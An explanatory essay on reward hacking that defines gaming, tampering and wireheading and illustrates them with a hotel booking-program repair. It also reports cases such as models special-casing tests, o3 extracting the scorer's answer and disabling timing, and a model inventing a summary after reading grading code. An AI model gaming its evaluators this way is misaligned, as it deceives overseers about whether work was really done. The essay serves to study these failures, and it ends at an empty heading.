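# Reward hacking by agents whose evaluators are imperfect external processes

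## Rewards, evaluators and intended goals

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an artificial agent a high score without achieving what its designers wanted. It arises wherever people train or select a system by scoring it, especially in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives numerical scores, and changes to get higher ones. The *reward* is the score, and the *evaluator* is the process that computes it, which may be a program, a trained model, a person, or some combination. The *intended goal* is what the designers want done, whether or not the evaluator can detect it.

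An evaluator measures a *proxy*, a quantity that usually goes along with the intended goal. Even in chess, the proxy needs to be chosen carefully. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The rules of chess at least define a win, whereas no rules define a good software repair. The Qwen Team (2026), drawing on their experience training Alibaba's coding models, conclude in *The Verification Horizon* that any check on an agent's work is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself".

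### One repair job, ten tests

Suppose a hotel's booking program counts one night too few whenever a stay runs across 29 February. A guest who arrives on 27 February 2028 and leaves on 2 March stays four nights but pays for three. The hotel gives a coding agent the code and a description of the bug.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that such an agent has two components: a large language model, which only takes in and returns text, and a harness, the ordinary code that surrounds the model. The harness sends the model the task. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The run ends when a reply contains no tool call.

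Ten automated tests then score the result. Each test gives the program one pair of dates, compares its answer with the correct number of nights, and adds a point if they match. Six tests use ordinary stays, and four use stays across 29 February in 2020 or 2024, so the faulty program scores six. The test file is in the same folder as the program, where the agent can open it.

In an honest repair, the agent finds that the program counts 28 days in every February and adds the leap-year rule. The program now scores ten, and the guest in 2028 pays for four nights.

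But the agent could also open the test file, copy the four pairs of dates that fail, and add a line to the program for each pair that returns the expected answer. For example, one line would return four if the arrival is 27 February 2024 and the departure is 2 March 2024. The program would then score ten, but it would still treat every February as having 28 days. The added lines cover only past stays, so the program would still charge every future guest who stays across 29 February for one night too few.

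The second repair is an *exploit*, a way of getting high reward without achieving the intended goal. It games the evaluator rather than tampering with it, because it leaves the tests alone. Programmers call this special-casing. *TestJack* (2026), on auditing benchmarks for coding agents, describes it as chains of conditions keyed to the exact inputs the tests use, and recommends changing one of those inputs slightly to see what happens. Here, moving the arrival date by a day would expose the exploit.

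Apart from the hotel, little in this example is contrived. Gui describes how developers build training tasks from public code in much the same way. They take a real bug report, restore the code to its state just before the fix, and keep tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The Qwen Team reduce the outcome to a single pass or fail, whereas the hotel's tests give a mark out of ten. Their automated review of one model's attempts at such tasks flagged 30% for fitting the code to tests the model could see. The flagged attempts passed less often than the model's attempts overall (52% against 60%), so the 30% figure shows how common the behaviour was but is little evidence of how much it helped.

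### The reinforcement learning loop

Training uses scores to change the agent. In Sutton and Barto's formulation, at each time step $t$ the agent receives a description of the current state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state. For the coding agent, an action is one reply from the language model, and the state is the history so far.

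The *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for selecting actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a coding agent, the language model supplies the policy, and the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities.

The total reward from a given step onwards is the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

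The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum, which suits tasks that have a definite end. In the hotel job every reward is zero until the tests run, so the return equals the final score. Because both the policy and the world can be random, the goal is to maximise the *expected* return, which is the probability-weighted average over possible runs. A policy that scores ten in half its runs and six in the other half has an expected return of eight.

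The loop is then: run the policy, score the run, adjust the weights, and repeat. One of the oldest rules for the adjustment, known as REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ for each action taken by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The step size $\alpha$ keeps the move small. $G$ is the return that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, commonly the average return of recent runs. The update therefore makes a run's actions more probable if its return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Newer methods add considerable complexity to this basic update.

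The evaluator enters the formula only through $G$. If recent runs average eight, an honest repair and a special-cased one both give $G - b = 2$, so the rule reinforces by the same factor whichever one the agent produces.

### The evaluator as a physical process

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the agent cannot control how its reward is computed. They treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, and they always include the computation of reward because it defines the task. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

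This convention is sensible for stating a problem, but an actual computer may not satisfy it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard theory, and the simulators that copy its structure, assume secure feedback, meaning that the reward the agent receives always matches the true one. Real evaluators consist of files, processors, cables and people in the same world in which the agent acts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) observes that the function computing the reward is typically a program on a nearby computer. It separates two quantities that the textbook merges: the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, and the observed reward, which is whatever number the agent receives.

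Between the world and the agent's weights, a score passes through four parts of the evaluator, and each can go wrong on its own.

The evaluator starts from its *inputs*. Everitt and Hutter (2018) argue in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that a real reward always depends on some observation of the state of the world, although theorists often write it as a function of the state itself. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver and so appears to be at its destination without having gone there. In the hotel job, the inputs are the contents of one folder after the agent has finished, and they don't include the guest of 2028.

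A *procedure* turns the inputs into a score. Here, it is a script that runs ten comparisons and counts the matches. A procedure can be wrong even when its inputs are perfect. The Qwen Team describe faulty training tasks, including some whose tests required a typo as the correct output and others whose tests checked something unrelated to the task.

The score then travels along a *channel* to the machine that does the training, perhaps as a printed line or as the status code a program returns when it stops to report success or failure. Gui lists exiting early with a success status among the known exploits. If the training system takes that code as the verdict, a program can pass by exiting before the tests have finished.

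Finally, the reward is stored in a *record* until the update uses it. In REALab, a simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, the record is a pair of blocks on the floor. The difference between their positions along one axis is the current reward, so an agent that bumps into the blocks changes its own reward. If it pushes the offset block, the error is temporary, because writing the next reward moves that block back into place. Pushing the base block causes a permanent error, because every later reward is measured from the wrong position. For the coding agent, the record is a log file or a few bytes of memory.

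### What different evaluators can observe

Evaluators differ most in their inputs. A fixed program such as a test suite receives only the finished product. The Qwen Team note that such tests can show whether a repair passes but not how the agent came by it, because an agent that worked out the fix and one that found the original fix online hand in the same files. Such tests are attractive because developers can generate them automatically and run them at the scale that training needs.

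A *learned reward model* is a neural network trained on people's feedback to score behaviour as they would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a user gives feedback on some of the agent's behaviour, the reward model learns from that feedback, and the model then supplies the agent's rewards while the user continues to correct the model. The scheme uses a model because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than a person can give. It also explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The model scores behaviour using what it learned from past feedback, and its only information about the intention behind that feedback comes from the examples. If no user ever rated a special-cased repair, the model has to extrapolate from other examples to score one.

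Human raters are closer to the intention, though perhaps not as close as one would expect. The Qwen Team notes that people often cannot say what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Raters' main limitation, however, is a lack of time and access. A programmer who read the four added lines would reject the repair within seconds, but a hotel manager who tried three bookings in July would approve it. The agent can also influence raters through what it shows them. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and could raise them by making the user dependent on addictive games, since the resulting preferences are easier to predict and satisfy.

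The fourth kind of evaluator is a language model judge that marks answers according to written instructions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. It also notes that judges are known to be influenced by the order of the answers and to favour long answers and their own. A judge receives only the text that its designers put in the prompt, which may be very little. In the experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge received the question, a reference answer and only the policy's final boxed result or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters of the response, so it received none of the reasoning before that point.

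*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, contrasts judges that only read a fixed log with newer systems that run their own checks in the live environment. One of these newer systems could, for example, make a booking for February 2028 and count the nights.

The Qwen Team describes the trade-offs roughly as follows: tests are cheap and relatively robust but check only a small part of what people want; language-model judges are cheap and closer to what people intend, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them; expert review is faithful and robust but always in short supply. This seems right about costs, but "relatively robust" is too generous a description of a test suite that an agent can pass by copying four dates.

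### Two roles of reward

In training, reward is a quantity in the rule that updates the policy's weights after it acts. The policy does not need to represent reward for this to work, as Turner (2022) emphasises in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner imagines a person who pushes a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each push strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising and grasping rubbish, and the robot need never consider the button. Turner proposes the term "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests pleasure.

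An agent can also plan to obtain reward by predicting what the evaluator will score highly and choosing its actions accordingly. Turner's criterion for the extreme case is that the agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Designers can build an agent to plan for reward from the start, and Everitt and Hutter analyse idealised agents of this type. Training might also produce one. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Anthropic on exploitable tasks, and its written reasoning displayed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

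The special-cased repair could come about in two ways. Earlier training may have strengthened a routine of opening the test file and copying in the expected values from failing tests, without any prediction about scores. Or the agent may have reasoned that the evaluator checks only four stays across 29 February, and that correct answers for those four would bring full marks. The added lines would be identical in both cases, but the agent's later behaviour might differ if the hotel replaced the tests with a programmer who read each repair. An agent following the routine would keep copying dates from any test file still in the folder, while an agent that planned for reward would attend to what the programmer was likely to read.

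## What counts as reward hacking

The hotel's agent copied the dates from the test file into the program and left the test file unchanged. It could instead have edited the test file so that all ten comparisons succeeded. Either exploit would produce a score of ten and charge the 2028 guest for three nights, but the two have different names and need different repairs.

### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

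*Reward hacking* covers both reward gaming and reward tampering. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a flaw in an evaluator that is running as its designers built it. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the evaluator itself: its inputs, its code, the feedback that trains it, or the score it outputs. Leike and colleagues, who took the word "tampering" from Everitt and Hutter, explained why the distinction matters in practice. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but it helps against tampering only if the agent can't bypass or change it.

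Everitt and colleagues further divide tampering into changing the function that computes the reward and changing the information that function receives. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent might tamper with the function by using this bug to give itself any score. *Wireheading*, in the narrow sense, is the extreme case in which the agent sets its own reward signal directly. The name refers to electrical stimulation of the brain.

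Gaming can be hard to distinguish from tampering with inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes. The camera still works as built, which suggests gaming, but the evaluator no longer receives any information about the office, which suggests tampering. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar real result, in which a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator believed it was grasping the object. In both cases, adding a second camera outside the agent's control would help more than deciding which term applies.

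### Two disputes over the name

Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" broadly. Their examples include a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward tracks its use of cleaning supplies, and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. Turner thinks this breadth has confused the debate about what trained models want. An agent that copies expected answers out of a test file has found an unintended solution to its task, while an agent that rewrites its reward function to return the largest possible number is pursuing the number itself. People have often seen agents copy answers, and because both behaviours are called reward hacking, they can easily take the copying as evidence for the separate claim that trained models want reward for its own sake.

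The main alternative term, "specification gaming", has the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, but they also include an agent that hijacks its own computer and sets its reward directly.

Writers also disagree about whether the term applies outside training. The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from cheating on a task set in a prompt, and shows that each can occur without the other. A reward model might teach a language model to write "genuinely" more often than its developers want, without the language model cheating on any task. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat, even though no flawed reward reinforced cheating. The essay would reserve "reward hacking"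 for exploiting a flawed reward during training.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a broader test. They count any action that a model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation function, whether or not the score ever changes the model's weights. The broad usage is more convenient, because an outsider can apply it without knowing how a company trained its model. The price is that the label carries no information about where the habit came from. (Skalse and colleagues gave a mathematical definition in 2022, but it describes a relation between two reward functions rather than something an agent does.)

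### The coin and the leap year

Reward hacking requires high reward, which rules out plain incompetence. An agent whose booking program crashes is not reward hacking, because the program fails both the guest and the tests.

The same requirement excludes a more interesting failure from reward hacking. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

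This is *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The evaluator was correct throughout, because it rewarded only getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If the designers had instead rewarded distance travelled to the right, as a simple proxy for getting coins, the same run past the coin would have earned full reward and counted as reward hacking.

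In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralisation from loss of skill. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, even though it could observe its reward becoming increasingly negative. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first test showed goal misgeneralisation. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

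Honest mistakes are harder to exclude, because they can get a perfect score. Suppose the hotel's agent, trying to fix the bug properly, adds a rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The program passes all ten tests and charges the guest of 2028 correctly. In 2100, which is not a leap year, it will charge for a night that doesn't exist. Read literally, both of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' conditions apply, because nobody intended the faulty rule and it scored highly.

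I think most people would agree that the mistake differs from an exploit because it doesn't depend on the gap in the tests. If the hotel had tested stays in 2016 and 2032 instead, the agent would have written the same rule, whereas a special-casing agent would have copied in different dates. We can make this comparison without access to the agent's thoughts. The distinction becomes less clear over a long training run, since an evaluator that passes a mistake also reinforces it.

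### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

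The score counter worked as built, so the circling is gaming. It is less clear whether the scoring rule or the environment was at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rule is flawed and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". A designer could have stopped the circling by changing the rule to reward progress around the course, or by changing the environment so that each target appeared only once.

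Whether the boat did anything wrong depends on what its designers wanted it for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who uses games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which algorithm gets the highest score, and exploiting a loophole is a good way to get it. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. A robot arm is at one end. Researchers wanted it to stack a red block but rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and it turned the block over. Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol to the surprise of human experts, is at the other end. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to distinguish such solutions. That is probably right in the middle of the spectrum but seems too strong at the ends, since the arm didn't stack the block and AlphaGo was meant to win at Go.

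### Domes and carbon dioxide

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, or threaten the people who decide what the counter receives. It could seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these wireheading. He hesitates to use the term if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be a terrible outcome but would really raise the pressure.

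Armstrong's definition of wireheading depends on how narrow the manipulated channel is. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people intended as a measure of that goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. The air around a few thousand barometers counts as narrow because it is a small part of the atmosphere. The boat in CoastRunners is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in the game. Running in circles for points in a rich game like SimCity would be closer to wireheading.

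This sense of "wireheading" is wider than the narrow one above, and most of it is what Everitt and colleagues would call tampering. In the narrower vocabulary, rewriting the counter is wireheading, the domes are tampering with inputs, and the carbon dioxide is gaming, because the barometers accurately measure a real rise in a badly chosen quantity. One commenter asked why the distinction matters when the solution is always a reward that matches the real goal. Another replied that different failures may need different solutions. The example supports this, since guards around the barometers would stop the domes but not the carbon dioxide.

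No definition will make the boundary sharp. Armstrong imagines the domes growing until they merge into one dome around the planet, with extra air inside. By then the AI has raised the pressure of the whole atmosphere, so at some point along the way it stopped wireheading. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple objective would favour medium-sized domes, so an optimising agent would jump from one extreme to the other. If so, borderline cases may be rarer in practice than in thought experiments, but they remain possible.

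### Chess and the meaning of "your ability"

In November 2026, Hoang found a borderline case in a small experiment with a real model, reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026). The experiment repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. The prompt listed Python and a chess library as available and did not mention a chess engine, but Astra used one, Stockfish, in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

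Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short file that defined it as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five new runs, Astra read the file first, never used the engine, and lost every game. Hoang then tested 41 wordings, none of which prohibited the engine, in three runs each, and the five most promising in ten new runs each. Astra used the engine in zero to three of the ten runs for each of those five. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" alone cut the rate to one in ten.

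At the usual 95% level, zero in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to about 26%. The drop from 20 out of 20 is still far too large to be chance, so the wording clearly mattered for this model on this task. But these results don't show that a definition eliminates the behaviour.

There is a decent case that the original behaviour was a fair reading of the request rather than an exploit. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, and a request to beat the best chess programs, with Python available, could easily be a request to build something that beats them. But if Stockfish picks the moves, the game measures Stockfish's chess ability rather than Astra's. Hoang grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves, but distinguishes failing to infer an implicit rule from knowingly breaking one. An earlier chess experiment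 by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) raises similar doubts. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged the experiment's evidence of specification gaming only "weakly plausible", citing questionable prompting and an imprecise definition of the property being tested.

None of this matters much for measurement. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by the evaluator's intent and deliberately leaves aside what the model understood, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. By that standard, and assuming Valentine's test was about unaided play, the 19 wins were reward gaming, while the draw earned nothing. It is still unclear whether Astra knowingly broke a rule. A model that had misread "ability" would change its behaviour once given a definition, but so would one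 that had understood the tester and exploited the loose wording.

### Is the term ill-defined?

Hoang's objection applies beyond chess. If the label "reward hacking" depends on the intended goal, it is vague whenever the goal is. For example, if a tester never decided whether tools were allowed, the tester's intentions can't settle whether using them was reward hacking.

This vagueness is a good reason to be careful with individual cases, but I doubt it invalidates the concept, because designers can remove it and see how much of the behaviour remains. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by altering coding tests until they contradicted the written task. In one example, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the test requires it to reject 7. The instructions give the written task priority over the tests, so any pass is a violation. OpenAI's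 GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on a version built from realistic software repairs, with one wrong expected value per task.

Clearer instructions reduced GPT-5's reward hacking much more on some tasks than on others. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, its rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest prompt, which told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. On the corresponding software repairs, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain nearly all of the behaviour on the programming problems but rather little of it on the repairs.

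Brendan Long, a reader of Hoang's post, gave a different reply, that it is dangerous to work with a system that needs extremely precise wording. Hoang could try 41 phrasings and keep the ones that worked, but someone with a practical task has to know beforehand that the agent will do what they meant.

### Evidence of intention

The boat had no instructions to misread, and its circling was reward gaming regardless of what, if anything, it intended. Intention matters when deciding how far to trust an agent on the next task. Four kinds of evidence bear on that decision.

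Explicit instructions are the most useful, because an agent that breaks a clear rule wasn't misled by the lack of one. Even then, it may have had an innocent reason. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task for a human and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software repairs fell from 54% to 9%, which suggests that much of its cheating came from having no approved way to give up. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

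An agent's written reasoning can show that it knew about the gap between what the evaluator checks and what the task requires. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, found that one file was empty, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. That is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. When the reasoning doesn't mention the gap, this is weaker evidence that the agent was unaware of it, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. The same researchers noticed that models mention such loopholes more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models also considered them more often.

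Comparing a model's behavior in two versions of a task can show what affects its choices without relying on its account of itself. In another of the researchers' tests, an email assistant sees a colleague's message suggesting that the user replace the email assistant in one version and a Slack assistant in the other. If the email assistant hides the message more often when it is the one to be replaced, something about its position is affecting its choice, though this doesn't establish a conscious plan.

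Concealment is weak evidence unless it involves a false statement. Astra's failure to mention Stockfish could mean that it was hiding something or that it treated using an engine as unremarkable. An invented summary presented as real is much stronger evidence, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues don't count the answer as gaming if the model discloses that the task description was missing.

| Case | High reward? | Intended goal achieved? | Label |
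|---|---|---|---|
| Copying four test dates into the booking program | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Treating every fourth year as a leap year | Yes | Until 2100 | Honest error |
| Running past the moved coin | No | No | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Circling for points in the boat race | Yes | No, if the goal is to finish | Gaming |
| Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Yes | No, if the goal is better weather | Gaming |
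| Putting domes over the barometers | Yes | No | Tampering with inputs |
| Rewriting the reward counter | Yes | No | Wireheading |
| Using Stockfish in a test of "your ability" | Yes, in 19 of 20 games | No, if the test is of unaided play | Gaming, perhaps unknowing |

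## Why a capable agent would exploit its evaluator

A boat that circles a lagoon and a chess player that consults Stockfish could be unrelated accidents. The argument for expecting such behaviour from capable agents in general has four premises:

1. Training or design selects the agent's behaviour for reward.
2. The evaluator and the intended goal disagree in some situations that the agent can reach.
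3. A capable agent can find such situations.
4. In some of them, an exploit pays better than the task.

If all four premises are true, a capable agent will tend to exploit its evaluator. It could still do nearly all its work honestly, because the premises only require exploits to be advantageous in some situations.

Training can select for behavior that earns reward even if the agent does not want reward. The REINFORCE rule makes actions more likely if they earned an above-average return. Researchers disagree about whether agents trained this way come to pursue reward itself.

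Krakovna and colleagues trace many mismatches between evaluator and goal to assumptions that designers don't notice making. The designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security flaws, because the question never came up. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that the difficulty will grow as agents produce more complex outputs. For example, an agent rewarded for developing widely used software might gain more by making it addictive than by making it useful. Even a small mismatch can matter, because optimisation pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the evaluator scores highest.

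Krakovna and colleagues also gave an early version of the premise about capability. A very good learning algorithm might find an intricate, unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one could end up closer to what the designers wanted.

### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

A natural reply is that a capable agent will also understand what people want, unlike the agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant to play it, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking.

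METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this explanation did not fit OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the scorer time it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time.

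METR added several instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still reward hacked in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, and that models may treat such tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

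An agent that understands its user can predict what the user would approve of, but whether it acts on that prediction depends on how people built and trained it. Under the REINFORCE rule, a run in which the model recognises the user's wishes and ignores them gets the same reinforcement as an honest run with the same score. Understanding can also make exploits easier, since an agent that knows how hotel managers think can guess that this one will test its work by trying three bookings in July.

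The people who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to get the highest score they could, and they understood the tasks, yet METR knows of only one who did the kind of thing o3 did. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which they used on rare occasions. Presumably they cared about honesty or their reputations as well as the money. An agent with comparable motives might also choose not to exploit its evaluator. Its understanding of what people intend would then be valuable, because developers can only train a model to follow people's intentions if it can recognise them.

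An agent can exploit its evaluator without malice. Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the designer's specification rather than on any flaw in the learning algorithm, which is working correctly when it finds a high-scoring solution. The UK's AI Security Institute took a similar view after it caught five models cheating on cybersecurity tests in 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the tests, the institute said that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive and depends heavily on a model's training techniques as well as its capability.

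### When an exploit pays

Suppose the hotel gives its agent a repair on which honest work succeeds with probability 0.6. Success earns 1 and the effort costs 0.2, so honest work is worth $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ on average. Special-casing the tests takes less effort and costs only 0.05. The evaluator accepts the special-cased program with probability $q$ and pays 1. Otherwise it catches the exploit and deducts 1. The exploit is therefore worth

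$$q - (1 - q) - 0.05 = 2q - 1.05.$$

At $q = 0.8$ the exploit's expected payoff is 0.55, better than honest work. At $q = 0.5$ it is −0.05, worse than doing nothing. Exploiting and honest work break even when $2q - 1.05 = 0.4$, at $q = 0.725$, so an evaluator that catches 28% of exploits would be just good enough to make honesty the better policy.

That encouraging figure depends on the deduction, which an ordinary test suite doesn't apply. It scores a failed exploit zero, like any other failed repair. Without the deduction, the exploit is worth $q - 0.05$ and the break-even point falls to $q = 0.45$, so the evaluator has to catch more than half of all exploits.

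Capability changes both sides of the comparison. A better programmer can write special cases that look more like a real repair, which raises $q$, but is also more likely to succeed honestly. If $h$ is the probability that honest work succeeds, and the deduction applies, the break-even is

$$q^* = \frac{h + 0.85}{2}.$$

Raising $h$ by 0.1 raises the break-even by 0.05, so exploits become more attractive as an agent improves only if $q$ grows more than half as fast as $h$. The following table uses invented probabilities for three agents on two repairs and assumes that an agent can give up without penalty.

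| Repair | Agent | $h$ | $q$ | Honest work | Exploit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 | Honest work |
| Ordinary | Middling | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Exploit |
| Ordinary | Strong | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 | Honest work |
| Hard | Weak | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.05 | Give up |
| Hard | Middling | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.55 | Exploit |
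| Hard | Strong | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.71 | Exploit |

As agents improve, they start to exploit the evaluator on both the ordinary repair and the hard one, but they later stop only on the ordinary repair. If the argument is right, most exploitation should occur on tasks that an agent cannot do honestly but can pretend to have done, and those tasks will get harder as agents improve.

The hotel could reward the agent for admitting failure. For the middling agent to prefer this to its exploit on the hard repair, the reward would have to exceed 0.55. But honest work on the ordinary repair is worth only 0.4 to the same agent, so it would then do best by admitting failure on every repair.

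Real models do not seem to follow this calculation closely. GPT-5 cheated far less on Zhong and colleagues' contradictory repair tasks once it could flag the task and quit, even though quitting did not pass the tests. A model that chose whatever scored best would have kept cheating. The calculation is better read as describing what training rewards than what a trained model computes before it acts.

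### Larger agents in simulated worlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of whether capability helps agents find exploits. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID-19 regulation, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, measured the true reward separately, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

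In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car from a slip road onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which left its passengers stranded but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

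The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. This makes it harder to predict reward hacking by extrapolating from smaller agents, which may show no sign of it.

The other four cases show that capability doesn't always lead to exploitation. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, and both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, letting it collect the survival reward without flying. In another version, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer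 training eventually did.

Two of the five declines are also debatable, because they depend on what Pan and colleagues included in the true reward. The larger COVID agent kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low by imposing restrictions early. The true reward also counted the political cost of restricting people before they could see a reason for it, so the agent scored worse. The larger insulin agent spent more on insulin but reduced its patient's medical risk, a trade many patients would choose. It scored worse because the true reward counted only money.

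Nobody was checking on these agents, so in the hotel's terms every exploit had $q = 1$ and no deduction. The results are good evidence that more capable agents can find exploits that weaker ones miss. We can infer little from them about how often an agent will use an exploit when it might be caught, or when it could do the task properly.

### Exploits after honest failure

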